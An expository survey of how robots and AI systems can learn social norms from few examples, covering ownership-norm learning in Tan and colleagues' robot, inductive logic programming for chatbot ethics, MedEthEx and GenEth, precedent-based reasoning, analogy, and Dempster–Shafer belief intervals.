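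A reprimand can then change these estimates. Suppose the robot knows the rule `forbid trash if ownedBy any`, tries to throw away a block, and hears that it must not. For each person A, the robot applies Bayes' rule:

P(A owns it | forbidden) = P(forbidden | A owns it) × P(A owns it) / P(forbidden).

Suppose A and B might each own the block, independently, with prior probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. The probability that neither owns it is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so before the reprimand the robot assigns a probability of 0.44 to the action being forbidden. Since the action is certainly forbidden if either of them owns the block, the reprimand raises the probability that A owns it to 0.3/0.44, or about 0.68, and the probability that B does to 0.2/0.44, or about 0.45. These add up to more than one because both might own it. The probability that at least one of them owns it rises to 1.

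What the robot infers from a reprimand also depends on the other rules it knows. If it also knew that it must not throw away red things, and the block was red, it would have expected the reprimand anyway and would not change its estimates of who owned the block. If its only rule concerned A's things, it would become certain that A owned the block and would leave the probability that B owned it at 0.2.

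This calculation assumes that the robot's rules are correct, but they may be wrong. Tan and colleagues write that the ideal solution would be to set a prior over rules and then use joint Bayesian inference about rules and owners. They knew of no principled way to choose such a prior, so they used a rule of thumb. If more than 10% of the permissions people have given conflict with the robot's rules, the robot tries to learn new rules. Otherwise it keeps its rules and revises its beliefs about owners. Tan later used a prior over rules in work with Oldenburg on Bayesian rule induction.

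The threshold has a side effect that the paper does not discuss. One conflict among nine permissions is 11%, while one among ten is exactly 10%. So a robot with fewer than ten permissions will revise its rules after any conflict, and one with more will attribute a single conflict to an unknown owner. This may be reasonable, since rules that have predicted many verdicts deserve more trust. But suppose 30 permissions have all fitted the rule about owned things, and someone stops the robot from throwing away a leaking battery that nobody owns. The robot will conclude that the battery has an owner, when in fact the person stopped it because of a norm it has not learned yet.

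Tan and colleagues also kept the robot from counting its own guesses as evidence. If it inferred an owner from a rule and then used that inference to train its classifier or to learn more rules, its confidence would grow without any new information. The classifier's predictions therefore feed into the inference from reprimands, but the results of that inference are not used to train the classifier. This makes the robot generalise less. After the reprimand in the example, it puts the probability that A owns the block at 68%, but it does not raise its estimate that A owns the similar block next to it. It would do so only if A claimed the first block out loud.

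### Results in simulation

The experiments used a simulated workspace with three agents and 20 blocks, each randomly given one of four colours. Each agent owned five blocks, and five belonged to nobody. Blocks with the same owner lay near each other. On average, owners touched their blocks every 10 seconds and other agents touched them every 1,000 seconds. The robot had to learn three norms: it must not throw away anything with an owner, pick up anything agent 2 owned, or collect anything red. Tan and colleagues averaged the results of each experiment over 100 trials.

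In the first experiment, the robot learned only from judged cases. It received verdicts on all the blocks, half of them or a quarter of them, and either knew the owners for certain or knew them with only 40% to 80% certainty. (The paper's text lists the middle condition as 75%, but its table has 50%, and a later remark about "at least 50%" agrees with the table.)

The baseline is a robot that learns nothing and assumes everything is allowed. The rules actually allow it to throw away only the five unowned blocks (25%), pick up only the 15 blocks that don't belong to agent 2 (75%), and collect only the blocks that are not red (roughly 75%), so its average accuracy is 0.583.

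The table shows the accuracy of the learned rules, followed by their F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the rules catch most of the forbidden cases and rarely forbid allowed ones.

| Blocks with verdicts | Owners known | Owners uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.995 / 0.995 | 0.889 / 0.840 |
| Half | 0.945 / 0.875 | 0.842 / 0.724 |
| A quarter | 0.787 / 0.523 | 0.761 / 0.519 |
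| Baseline (no learning) | 0.583 / 0 | 0.583 / 0 |

In the top row, the robot has verdicts on all 20 blocks, so the figure of 0.995 shows that its rules can summarise cases it has already seen, but doesn't test whether they can predict unfamiliar ones. The result for half the blocks is better evidence of generalisation. If Tan and colleagues also scored the rules on all 20 blocks in this condition, and the rules fitted the ten judged blocks perfectly, then the rules were right about 89% of the other ten.

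On the same assumptions, a robot given a quarter of the verdicts would be right about 72% of the time on the unjudged blocks. A robot that always forbade throwing away and always allowed the other two actions would do slightly better, at 75%. But its average F1 score would be only about 0.29, compared with 0.523 for the learned rules, because it would never identify a forbidden pick-up or a forbidden red block.

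Unsurprisingly, five judged blocks are too few. If the five are drawn at random, there is a 19% chance that none of them belongs to agent 2. In those trials the robot never sees a forbidden pick-up, so no learning method could find the norm from the verdicts.

Tan and colleagues also read the learned rules. When the robot knew the owners and had verdicts on at least half the blocks, its rules generally meant much the same as the real ones. With fewer verdicts or uncertain owners, they often meant something considerably different, even where they predicted most verdicts correctly. For example, agent 2's blocks all lie in one part of the workspace, so a rule against picking up anything in that area would make the right predictions until someone moved a block. Tan and colleagues reply that a person who notices a wrong rule can state the right one. This is an advantage of readable rules, but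 it depends on someone reading them.

In a second experiment, the robot received the true owners and the verdicts for half the blocks and had to predict who owned the rest. Its accuracy was 0.904 when it ignored rules, 0.897 when it also made inferences from rules it had learned, and 0.896 when it had the correct rules from the start. The inferences made little difference because the robot was already told the true owners. Tan and colleagues report that the robot does infer the correct owners when it receives only verdicts, but they give no figures.

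The last experiment comes closest to real use. Someone tells the robot to collect all the blocks, or to throw them all away, without breaking norms it does not know yet. Whenever it gets a block wrong, it is told whether the action is allowed and, if ownership matters, who owns the block. If nobody corrects it, it stores its own prediction as a new example.

| Task | Mistakes | Mistakes with no learning | Accuracy of the rules | Accuracy about owners |
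|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect everything | 6.30 | 8.75 | 0.975 | 0.344 |
| Throw everything away | 6.32 | 15 | 0.877 | 0.822 |

A robot that learned nothing would wrongly throw away the 15 owned blocks. To collect a block, the robot also has to pick it up, so it may collect only blocks that are neither red nor agent 2's. On average, 0.75 × 0.75 × 20 = 11.25 blocks meet this condition, so a robot that collected all 20 would make 8.75 mistakes.

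The robot beat both baselines, and it learned the rules for collecting almost perfectly while knowing little about who owned most of the blocks. It had heard only about agent 2's blocks, and those were the only ones whose owner mattered. But the paper's count of mistakes combines violations with blocks that the robot needlessly refused to touch. This matters most when the robot is throwing things away. A robot that refused to throw away anything would be useless for the task, but it would never break the norm and would make only five mistakes, fewer than the 6.32 of the robot that learned. To judge how safely the robot learns, we would need to know how many of its 6.32 mistakes involved throwing away a block that belonged to someone.

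Storing uncorrected predictions works in this simulation because the teacher catches every mistake. In a real home, people are often out of the room, so the robot might throw away a letter, hear no objection, and record that this was allowed.

None of these experiments measured how well the robot learns norms from stated rules. Tan and colleagues expect a mixture of stated rules and cases to work better than cases alone, which is plausible, but their evidence for one-shot learning is the demonstration on the physical robot.

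### The demonstrations on Baxter

In a video, Tan asks the robot Baxter to clear the workspace. When it is about to throw away a red object, Tan says, "No Baxter, that's mine!" The robot takes this as a prohibition on that object, a claim of ownership and a general norm about Tan's things. It finishes clearing the workspace but leaves the other red objects, because its classifier correctly predicts that they are also Tan's.

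One reprimand changed how the robot treats several objects, but the search for rules contributed little to this. The system interpreted "that's mine" as a stated rule covering all of Tan's things, although the speaker had not literally stated one. The classifier extended the rule to the other red objects. A reprimand of only "No, Baxter!" would have given the robot neither a rule nor an owner.

Next, Jake Brawer, the second author, tells the robot to throw away an object that it believes is Tan's. It apologises and refuses. Brawer then claims to be the object's only owner and repeats the command, and the robot obeys. This shows that the robot applies its norm to whatever Tan currently owns and can adjust when an object changes owner. But anyone can bypass the norm by lying, because the robot has no way to weigh a stranger's claim against what Tan said earlier.

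The pictures show that the object in this scene was the one Tan had stopped the robot from throwing away, so the database should still have contained a prohibition on throwing it away. That prohibition would have been enough for the robot to refuse without any general norm. It should also have blocked the second command, whoever owned the object, and the paper does not explain how Brawer's claim overrode it.

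### What the robot cannot learn

The robot's norms apply only to its own actions, so it has learned only part of a social norm. If it saw Brawer throw away Tan's photograph, it would have no rule against what he did.

The robot also cannot represent time. Given an ordinary remark such as "You can borrow my drill until Friday," it can only store a permanent permission to use the drill. According to Tan and colleagues, it also cannot represent an owner's rights and duties, decide between conflicting norms or goals, or learn a norm by watching what people do with each other's things.

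The robot's fixed vocabulary may be its most serious limit, because the robot gives no sign when it lacks the right condition. If people forbid it to touch things that are hot or fragile, and it has no conditions for heat or fragility, it will either find a colour or place that happens to fit the cases or keep a list of individual objects. Tan and colleagues suggest that future robots could learn new actions, objects and meanings from people. But with a larger vocabulary, more rules would fit the same few cases, so the robot would need more verdicts or a better way of choosing among the rules.

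### Later work on ownership

Several later systems learn who owns what but don't address ownership norms. *An Interactive Learning Framework for Item Ownership Relationship in Service Robots* (2023) describes a robot that links people to the items it sees them carrying and can also learn owners from what users tell it.

In *Whose Is This?*, Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) use a language model to guess owners from people's household roles and a record of who used what. For each object, their system builds a set of plausible owners using a statistical method that aims to include the true owner at least 80% of the time. It asks a person when it is too uncertain. In a simulated home with a father, a mother, a son and 34 objects, it identified the exact set of owners for 98.8% of the objects.

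But it asked 28.4 questions on average to get there. Without questions, its accuracy fell to 57.4%, slightly below the 58.8% of a simple method that assigns each object to whoever used it last. Hashimoto and colleagues label that method with Tan's name, but the 2019 system also used position, colour and people's claims. The comparison still shows that the last user can be an unreliable clue to ownership. The method was right about all the objects that only one person used, but only 60% of those that people sometimes borrowed and 11% of those they shared. In the 2019 simulation nobody shared anything, and owners touched their own blocks a hundred times as often as anyone else did.

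In *COOL*, Huber, Hammele and Pirk (2026) try to have a robot learn who owns what without asking. The robot watches people over long periods and treats drinking from a mug, for example, as better evidence of ownership than holding it. It can also conclude that an object is shared or that its owner is unknown. On three hours of a television sitcom, the system answered 84% of questions about ownership correctly, but accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers swapped half of the people's identities. In a real office, the robot reached the right object in at least nine out of ten runs on each of the four tasks that involved ownership. It uses what it has learned to carry out requests such as "Find my backpack", but it does not learn whether it may pick the backpack up or whether somebody else may ask for it.

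This work could fill the weakest of the 2019 robot's three stores, but a robot that knew every owner would still need to know the norms and act on them. Tan and colleagues' robot checks its rules before each action, so once it has adopted a stated rule, it will follow it wherever it recognises that the conditions hold. More flexible planning systems do not always do this. *NormAct* (2026) tested whether planners for robots and simulated agents comply with unspoken norms. Telling the planners the relevant rule raised compliance from 0.7% to 71.3% for staying out of private rooms, and from 0% to 50% for returning shared objects.

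## Learning rules from judged cases, or deciding by the cases themselves

Each time a household corrects a robot, the robot gains a judged case, and it can use these cases in two ways. It can search for general rules that fit the verdicts and act on those rules, as Tan and colleagues' robot does. Or it can keep the cases and settle each new situation by comparing it with them, much as a court follows precedent. Researchers have mostly tested both methods on ethical dilemmas, company codes and legal disputes rather than household norms, but the problem of generalising from a few verdicts is the same.

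### Searching for rules that fit

Inductive logic programming is a branch of machine learning in which the learner searches for rules written in logic. The learner starts with positive examples, negative examples, and background knowledge B, which it takes to be true. It looks for a set of rules H such that B and H together imply every positive example and none of the negative ones. To learn a prohibition, the learner can use cases labelled "forbidden" as positive examples and cases labelled "allowed" as negative ones.

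Background knowledge lets a learner apply each example to more cases. Suppose B contains the rule that anything in Casey's desk drawer belongs to Casey. A robot that has learned from a case about a mug not to touch Casey's things can then apply this to a stapler in the drawer, even though no judged case involved a stapler. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, give this as the reason the method can generalise from few examples.

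The designer also restricts the hypothesis space with *mode declarations*, which are templates that a rule must match for the program to consider it. One kind specifies what a rule may conclude, and the other specifies which conditions it may contain.

*Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) uses this method to teach a customer-service chatbot which answers are unethical. A company's code of conduct may require honesty without explaining what honesty means for an advertisement, so the chatbot learns more detailed rules from answers that a trainer has judged. In the paper's example, a rule can only conclude that an answer is unethical, and it can use only three conditions: the answer lacks supporting evidence, it exploits the customer's emotions, and it spreads a false belief.

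With three possible faults, there are eight kinds of answer and 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort them into ethical and unethical. The templates let a rule require a fault but never its absence, so an extra fault can't make an unethical answer ethical. Only 20 of the 256 sortings meet this condition. The table goes through the first five cases, treating any fault that the example does not mention as absent.

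| The judged answer | Verdict | What the program then counts as unethical | Sortings left, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks evidence | unethical | every answer | 6 |
| Has evidence | not unethical | answers without evidence | 5 |
| Exploits emotions and spreads a false belief | unethical | answers without evidence | 4 |
| Exploits emotions only | not unethical | answers without evidence, and answers that spread a false belief | 2 |
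| Does neither | not unethical | no change | 2 |

The first answer calls a product a healthy way to lose weight, with no evidence for the claim. The program learns from this one case that all answers are unethical, which is the simplest rule that fits. A chatbot that followed this rule could not answer any customer. But the program also stores the most detailed rule that the case supports, which is that an answer is unethical if it lacks evidence. When the second case shows that the general rule is too broad, the program takes the missing condition from the stored rule.

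The third row is odd because the published example leaves the rule in force unchanged, even though that rule does not cover an answer whose listed faults are a false belief and an appeal to emotions. The example adds a second rule only after the fourth case. The two sortings remaining at the end differ on answers that spread a false belief without exploiting anyone's emotions. The program counts such answers as unethical, though none of the cases is of this kind, including a sixth that repeats the faults of the third.

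Dyoub and colleagues ran the program on a small set of examples and published no accuracy figures. *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version that monitors the answers of a chatbot or a human employee. If no rule yields a verdict, a human supervisor labels the case, and the program learns a rule from it. One learned rule is that an answer is unethical if it uses a sensitive slogan that is not relevant. The program assumes that a slogan is irrelevant until told otherwise, so it judges "ProductX is environmentally friendly" unethical but withdraws the verdict if someone adds that the environment is relevant to this purchase. Norms with exceptions need this kind of reasoning. The 2021 system has also had only a very small test, and people still have to write its mode declarations by hand.

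*Normative Design Using Inductive Learning* (Corapi and colleagues, 2011) applies the same kind of search to an existing set of rules. The designer of a rule system for software agents writes use cases, each with a sequence of events and the outcome that should follow. The program then proposes new rules, or changes to the old ones, that would produce those outcomes. This is closer to the situation of a robot that leaves the factory with some norms and has to adjust them to a household.

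### Principles from ethicists' verdicts

Papers on two older systems report more about their results. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that advises healthcare workers on one dilemma, whether to accept a competent adult's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind.

The program describes each case by the duties to prevent harm, to do good, and to respect the patient's autonomy. Each of the two actions gets a number for each duty, from −2 (serious violation) to +2 (maximal satisfaction). This dilemma has only 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases. If the refusal is accepted, the patient may suffer no harm, some harm or severe harm, and may miss out on no improvement in quality of life, some improvement or a great one. The refusal itself is either fully autonomous or not.

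MedEthEx learned from four of them.

| The patient refuses | Harm from accepting | Benefit lost | Fully autonomous? | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, on long-held religious grounds | severe | great | yes | accept |
| Medicine that would only ease some symptoms, because of a false rumour | none | some | no | accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, because he denies having cancer | some | some | no | try again |
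| Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, apparently out of depression | none | great | no | try again |

The program also got four negative examples by swapping the right and the wrong action in each case. It then compared the two actions duty by duty and learned when one is preferable to the other. The principle it learned is that the worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or deprive the patient of a great benefit. Anderson and colleagues report that this principle also covers the other 14 cases.

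Learning from only four of the 18 cases is impressive, but someone who knew the subject chose those four. The surgery case is the only one of the 18 in which the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it does no harm but loses a great benefit. Four cases drawn at random would leave it out 78% of the time, and the program would then have to guess whether a great benefit alone justifies trying again. The answers counted as correct came from two bioethicists' published views and from the ethicist on the project, so the result shows that the principle reproduces those views, not that other experts would share them.

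In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) extended the method to any dilemma between two actions and let the list of duties grow during training. An ethicist enters a case, names the features that matter and gives a verdict. If two cases have identical features but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction. The ethicist must then either name a feature that distinguishes the cases or record the existing features on a finer scale.

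One of their examples is a car that can take control from its driver. The ethicist judged six cases, deciding, for example, that the car should leave the driver alone when he is speeding to a hospital with a passenger, and take over when he is about to hit a person and has not begun to brake. The program learned a principle with five clauses, any one of which is enough to make an action preferable.

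Six cases are too few to produce a consistent principle. According to one clause, an action is preferable whenever it does more to keep the car in its lane, whatever else it does. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian. Under that clause, taking control is preferable, since it would keep the car in its lane, but under the clause about preventing harm, it is preferable to leave the driver in control. The principle therefore ranks each action above the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that the principle is incomplete and expect more cases to refine it.

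Five ethicists each answered 28 multiple-choice questions to test GenEth's principles in four domains. Their answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 instances, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. One of the five had worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112, or 85%. But 60% of the questions were cases from the training set, and in the driving domain only two of the eight questions were new. The paper gives no separate figure for new questions, so the 88% mostly measures whether other ethicists share the verdicts that the program learned from.

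### Letting old cases bind new ones

The alternative comes from the study of common law, in which earlier decisions constrain later ones even when no legislator has written a rule. Rotolo, Di Florio and Governatori (2025) summarise the philosopher John Horty's basic test for this constraint, which is an argument *a fortiori*, or from a stronger case. A court must follow a precedent if the new case has at least all the facts that favoured the earlier outcome and no facts against that outcome that were absent from the earlier case.

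In Horty's *reason model*, the person deciding a case also says which facts justified the outcome. The relevant facts are called *factors*, and each factor always favours the same side. The decision ranks the stated reason above any combination of the opposing factors that were present. A later decision is not allowed if it would require the opposite ranking.

Suppose the robot is about to clear Casey's half-full mug from the table because it is in the way of the cleaning. A person forbids this and gives Casey's ownership as the reason. The verdict establishes that "has an owner" outweighs "is in the way".

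| New object | For moving it | Against moving it | What follows from the verdict on the mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake's plate | in the way | has an owner | the robot must leave it |
| Casey's teapot | in the way, leaking onto a laptop | has an owner | the question is open |

The robot must leave the plate, because moving it would imply that being in the way outweighs having an owner. The plate's being empty makes no difference, because the person did not give the half-full mug's contents as a reason. The basic a fortiori test uses all the factors, so it would not have settled whether to move the plate.

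The leaking teapot is different because nobody has yet compared ownership with a leak. A person could let the robot move it without contradicting the old verdict, as long as the reason is the leak and not that the teapot is in the way. That decision would rank "leaking onto a laptop" above "has an owner", and the robot would have to respect both this ranking and the old one from then on. A person could equally decide that the robot must leave the teapot alone.

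This makes learning much more cautious than in the chatbot example, where the first verdict led the chatbot to reject every possible answer. With two factors on each side, there are nine combinations in which both sides have something in their favour. The verdict on the mug settles two of them, the mug itself and the plate, and leaves seven open. The model does not specify what the robot should do in an open case, so the designer has to add a policy, such as asking someone or leaving things where they are.

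Canavotto and Horty (2022), in *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning*, propose that machines could acquire norms in this way. Different people would decide cases as they came up, and each decision would add a little to a shared ranking of reasons, so nobody would have to write a complete code in advance. One of their illustrations is a robot childminder that would get its norms from such decisions. Thoelke (2024), in *Towards a generalized Reason model*, sees the model as a possible compromise between hand-written rules, which scale poorly, and machine learning from data, which is hard to inspect.

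Some researchers want to infer more from cases than this. *Empirical Investigation of Reasoning with Legal Cases* describes a theory in which the ranking of reasons reflects a ranking of values. If ownership outweighed tidiness because respect for people matters more than a clean table, the robot could infer that it should not open a diary to find out where to shelve it, even though no earlier case involved a diary. The robot learns more from each verdict this way, but it may infer the wrong value, since the person may have cared about the coffee instead.

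Researchers also disagree about whether Horty's model really reasons from cases. *Aarm Wrestling*, a comparison of theories of precedent, treats the model as rule-based because each decision comes with a reason that works like a small rule, and compares it with a model based on analogy. The paper concludes that the better choice depends on what a theory of legal reasoning is for and on one's assumptions about law.

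### Finding the right analogy

A learner that reasons by analogy looks for the most similar stored case and copies its verdict, but that case may be similar in the wrong respects. *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* (Blass and Forbus, 2015) uses two dilemmas in which a bomb in a restaurant will kill nine guests. In one, somebody could throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one guest. In the other, somebody could throw a guest onto the bomb. People generally find the first action acceptable and the second not. One explanation is that the death on the patio is a side effect, whereas the second plan uses the guest as a means. A learner that knows only one of these dilemmas will find it a very close match for the other and copy the wrong verdict.

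Blass and Forbus tested whether it helps to merge similar cases. Their program represents each case as a set of facts and relations. When two cases are similar enough, it combines them into a *generalisation*, replaces the particular people and objects with abstract ones, and records how often each fact occurred. In later comparisons it ignores facts that occurred too rarely, so after a few cases it drops details such as bombs and trolleys and keeps what the cases have in common.

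They used eight dilemmas, in four pairs that were easy to confuse, and treated the majority view of participants in an earlier psychological study as correct. For each dilemma, the program trained on every possible selection of the other seven. It then retrieved its closest match from the generalisations alone, from the separate cases alone, or from both together. As a benchmark, they compared the new dilemma with every stored case, which would not be feasible with a lifetime of cases.

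With one to four training cases, the three methods did about equally well. With five to seven, generalisations alone did significantly better than the other two and matched the exhaustive comparison. Generalisations alone gave the right answer every time with all seven cases. The program also needed a second search less often with generalisations (25% of the time) than with separate cases (35%).

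The accuracy figures measure how often the program found a usable analogy, because it could not give a wrong answer in these dilemmas. It rejected any analogy whose implications contradicted facts it already had, which left only the right answer or none. A robot in a kitchen would rarely have enough facts to rule out every bad analogy.

The program's generalisations also fall between rules and cases. Blass and Forbus call them pseudo-rules because the program uses them like precedents, but they contain only what several cases share. With fewer than five cases there was little to merge, so keeping the cases separate had no disadvantage. This experiment gives no reason to prefer either form of storage for a robot with very few verdicts.

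### What each method does with difficult verdicts

The choice between rules and cases matters more when verdicts conflict. Suppose Casey forbids moving a mug on Monday and allows it on Tuesday, and nothing in the robot's data distinguishes the two occasions. No rule can then fit both verdicts. A learner that requires a perfect fit will find no rule unless it discards an example or gets a new condition, which GenEth prompts the ethicist to supply. Anderson and colleagues avoid the problem by training only on cases where experts agree. Tan and colleagues' robot allows a rule to contradict a few examples, so it can miss a real change in the norm.

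Conflicting precedents are also a problem for the reason model, because the usual version assumes that the stored cases are consistent. Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, drops this assumption and studies a more general version that Horty had suggested. Its basic rule is that old conflicts may stay but a new decision must not add any. If Monday's and Tuesday's verdicts rank ownership and tidiness in opposite ways, the robot has no guidance on that comparison, but its other precedents still bind. This suits a household better than a search that fails altogether, although it doesn't show which verdict Casey regrets.

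The two approaches also handle exceptions differently. A robot that has learned a rule about owned things will apply it until someone corrects it, so it will let the teapot leak onto the laptop and learn the exception afterwards. In the reason model, the leak reopens the question before the robot acts. The drawback is that any new factor on the other side reopens it, however weak. If "would look nicer elsewhere" counts as a factor in favour of moving things, no earlier verdict on ownership will bind the robot in an untidy room until someone has ruled on that factor too.

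Many facts also come in degrees. A drip and a flood are both leaks, but a person who tells the robot to ignore a drip has not settled what to do about a flood. Horty has a version of the model for such facts, and *From Cases to Decisions through ASP* (Chroust, 2025) examines its strengths and weaknesses. MedEthEx handles degrees more simply, with its scale from −2 to +2.

Both approaches produce decisions that people can inspect. With a learned rule, the robot can report which conditions held. Dyoub and colleagues cite an experiment in which people could not work out a concept from the data but could apply the rule that a program had learned. A robot that follows precedents can point to an earlier decision, and the person who made it may still be in the house to say whether the comparison is fair. GenEth can explain itself in both ways, since it can trace each clause of its principle to the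 cases that led to it. For example, a person who objects to the clause about lane-keeping can find the case behind it, in which a driver drifts in and out of a lane with nothing ahead.

### Who chose the conditions?

All these programs learn from cases that somebody has already described in the right terms. The chatbot learns that answers which spread false beliefs are unethical, but a person has to tell it which ones do. In the 2021 version, the background knowledge lists "environmentally friendly" as a sensitive slogan. MedEthEx has to be told whether a refusal is fully autonomous, which is often what doctors and families disagree about. Critics can reasonably say that whoever chose the conditions and decided when they hold made most of the moral judgments before the learning began.

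For MedEthEx, we can count how many possibilities the coding rules out. There are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to assign "accept" or "try again" to the 18 cases. The coding fixes a direction for each duty. More harm or more lost benefit can only strengthen the argument for trying again, and full autonomy can only weaken it. Only 175 of the assignments respect all three directions. Without the coding, a learner would need 11 verdicts to narrow the possibilities that far.

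The four training verdicts reduce the 175 to three, which agree on 16 of the 18 cases. So the coding and the four verdicts together settle 12 of the 14 cases the program had not seen, whatever learning method it uses. How the program chooses among the three rules affects only the other two cases, where a refusal that is not fully autonomous would cause harm without losing any other benefit. MedEthEx therefore generalises well mainly because of how people described the cases.

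The experiment on analogies has a similar weakness, because Blass and Forbus' program was given the parts of the principle, though not the principle itself. Before comparing anything, the program used hand-written rules to establish whether an action violated a value such as not killing, how many people it affected, and whether it harmed someone directly as a means of saving others. This last distinction separates the two bomb dilemmas. The solved cases also contained a justification of the right choice.

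One reply is that the vocabulary need not be fixed in advance. GenEth adds a feature whenever two verdicts would otherwise contradict each other, so the designer no longer has to foresee every feature. This answers only part of the objection, because a person still has to say what the missing feature is. The program will also fail to detect that a relevant feature is missing if the two cases differ in some irrelevant feature already listed.

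Another reply is to avoid having the cases coded by people who want the program to succeed. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008), in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, had a language-processing system translate the text of psychological dilemmas into logic, partly to make it harder to tailor the descriptions to the desired result. Blass and Forbus used the same approach, though they had to correct some translations by hand, for example by adding that when a trolley hits a bus, the passengers die.

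Precedents can also help decide whether a condition holds. In law, a judge may rule first on a narrower question and then use the answer as a factor in a broader one. In *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, Canavotto and Horty argue, against Trevor Bench-Capon, that such intermediate steps play a role in how precedent constrains decisions. A household robot could treat "belongs to Casey" as an intermediate factor. Verdicts about desks, labels and gifts would settle who owns a thing, and other verdicts would settle what ownership forbids. People would still choose the basic factors, but those could be plainer facts that they are less likely to disagree about, such as where an object is.

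The most convincing defence is a more modest one, that choosing the conditions is a separate task from ranking them, and a designer can choose them for many households at once. Most people would accept that ownership, breakage and spilled coffee matter, but they differ on which matters more, and a robot can learn that from a few local verdicts. Anderson and Anderson make the related point that when experts disagree, a program that separates features, degrees and weights shows which of these the disagreement is about. But the defence works only for norms whose conditions are familiar, since a fixed vocabulary leaves out whatever the designer never thought of.

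Current work on precedents aims to automate more of the description. The WWTF, a Viennese research fund, describes a project led by Agata Ciabattoni, John Horty and Cristinel Mateis that combines language processing, logic and legal reasoning. The project is meant to translate large collections of norms, such as traffic regulations, into a form that machines can apply and explain, and to build complex norms out of simple decisions. Traffic regulations are written rules, so a legislator has already chosen the terms. In a home, the robot would have to describe the scene itself. A language model could label an answer as "spreads a false belief" or a refusal as "not fully autonomous", and a logic program could then apply the learned rule without error. But the contested judgement would be in the labels, and the readable rule would not show how the model had produced them. A fair test would give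 the whole system raw descriptions of new cases and count labelling mistakes separately from mistakes in the rules.

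## Learning from teachers who are uncertain or disagree

Most of the learners described so far treat each verdict as correct. But a household robot has several teachers, and some may guess, contradict each other, or deliberately teach it something harmful. So it has to work out how much to trust what it hears.

### No evidence and split evidence

A robot should treat a lack of evidence about a norm differently from disagreement about it. Suppose nobody has told the robot whether it may enter the study, while ten people have said it may vacuum during dinner and ten others have said it may not. If it represents each belief with a single probability, it will probably use 0.5 for both. But one statement about the study, which anyone in the house could provide, should change its estimate considerably. Another opinion about vacuuming should change very little, and the robot would do better to find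 out who objects and why. The distinction matters most when examples are few, because the robot then has little information about most norms and has to decide what to ask.

Probability theory can distinguish the two situations if the robot assigns a probability to every possible share of people who approve. With the add-one method used earlier for act-based rules, one approval raises the estimate for the study from 0.5 to 0.67, while a twenty-first opinion raises the estimate for vacuuming only to 0.52. Dempster–Shafer theory instead leaves part of the robot's belief uncommitted.

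### Mass, belief and plausibility

The robot starts with a list of possible answers, here "forbidden" and "permitted", exactly one of which is true. For each piece of evidence, it divides one unit of *mass* among the answers. It can also give mass to a set of answers when the evidence does not distinguish between them. Mass on the whole list is uncommitted.

The *belief* in an answer is the mass that directly supports it, and its *plausibility* is all the mass that does not contradict it:

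Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over every set B contained in A

Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A)

The interval between them shows how much the robot still doesn't know. It runs from 0 to 1 when the robot has no evidence, and is narrow and centered around 0.5 when the robot has plenty of evenly split evidence.

Suppose Alexis tells the robot that the study is forbidden, and Blake tells it that the study is permitted. The robot assigns a belief mass of 0.6 to "forbidden" based on Alexis's word and 0.5 to "permitted" based on Blake's, and leaves the rest of each source's mass uncommitted. Dempster's rule of combination multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and assigns each product to the answer compatible with both.

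| | Blake: permitted (0.5) | Blake: uncommitted (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alexis: forbidden (0.6) | contradiction, 0.30 | forbidden, 0.30 |
| Alexis: uncommitted (0.4) | permitted, 0.20 | uncommitted, 0.20 |

The rule discards the contradictory 0.30 and divides the other products by the remaining 0.70. This gives about 0.43 for "forbidden", 0.29 for "permitted" and 0.29 uncommitted. The interval for "forbidden" therefore runs from 0.43 to 0.71.

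We can read 0.6 as the chance that Alexis is a reliable source, and assume that an unreliable source provides no information. Alexis and Blake contradict each other, so they cannot both be reliable. The rule removes that possibility and rescales the probabilities of the others.

### The library and the boardroom

Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017), in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, attach such an interval to every norm, along with the context in which the norm holds. They write a norm as D with subscript C and superscript [α, β], followed by an action A. D is "obligatory", "forbidden" or "permitted", C is the context, α is the belief and β is the plausibility. For example, an agent might assign [0.9, 1] to the norm that yelling is forbidden in the library, and [0.3, 0.6] to the norm that talking is forbidden there.

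They based this format on two experiments about how people think of norms. In the first, 100 people looked at pictures of everyday scenes and typed what one may, must or must not do there. The norms depended heavily on the scene. Among the seven most common answers for each scene, 95% of the required actions and 84% of the permitted ones were unique to that scene. In the second, 360 people judged 14 actions per scene, half of them taken from other scenes.

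These yes-or-no answers, which are judged cases, became the learner's data. For each answer, the program updates the belief by taking a weighted average:

new belief = p₁ × old belief + p₂ × belief given the new answer,

where p₁ and p₂ add up to 1. It updates the plausibility in the same way. Suppose p₂ is 0.1, and the program treats each answer as certain. Starting from [0, 1], a "yes" moves the interval to [0.1, 1], and a "no" after that moves it to [0.09, 0.9]. Each answer shrinks the interval by a tenth, whether or not it agrees with the earlier ones. The width therefore measures how many answers the program has received, and the position of the interval reflects how many of them were "yes".

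In the test, two simulated agents moved from a library into a boardroom. Agent 1 always knew which room it was in. Agent 2 was unsure near the boardroom door, so it counted the answers it got there towards both rooms. The table shows some of the final intervals for whether an action is permitted.

| Action | People who said yes | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 42% | 0.27–0.64 | 0.57–0.78 |
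| Talking in the boardroom | 100% | 0.62–1.00 | 0.69–0.91 |
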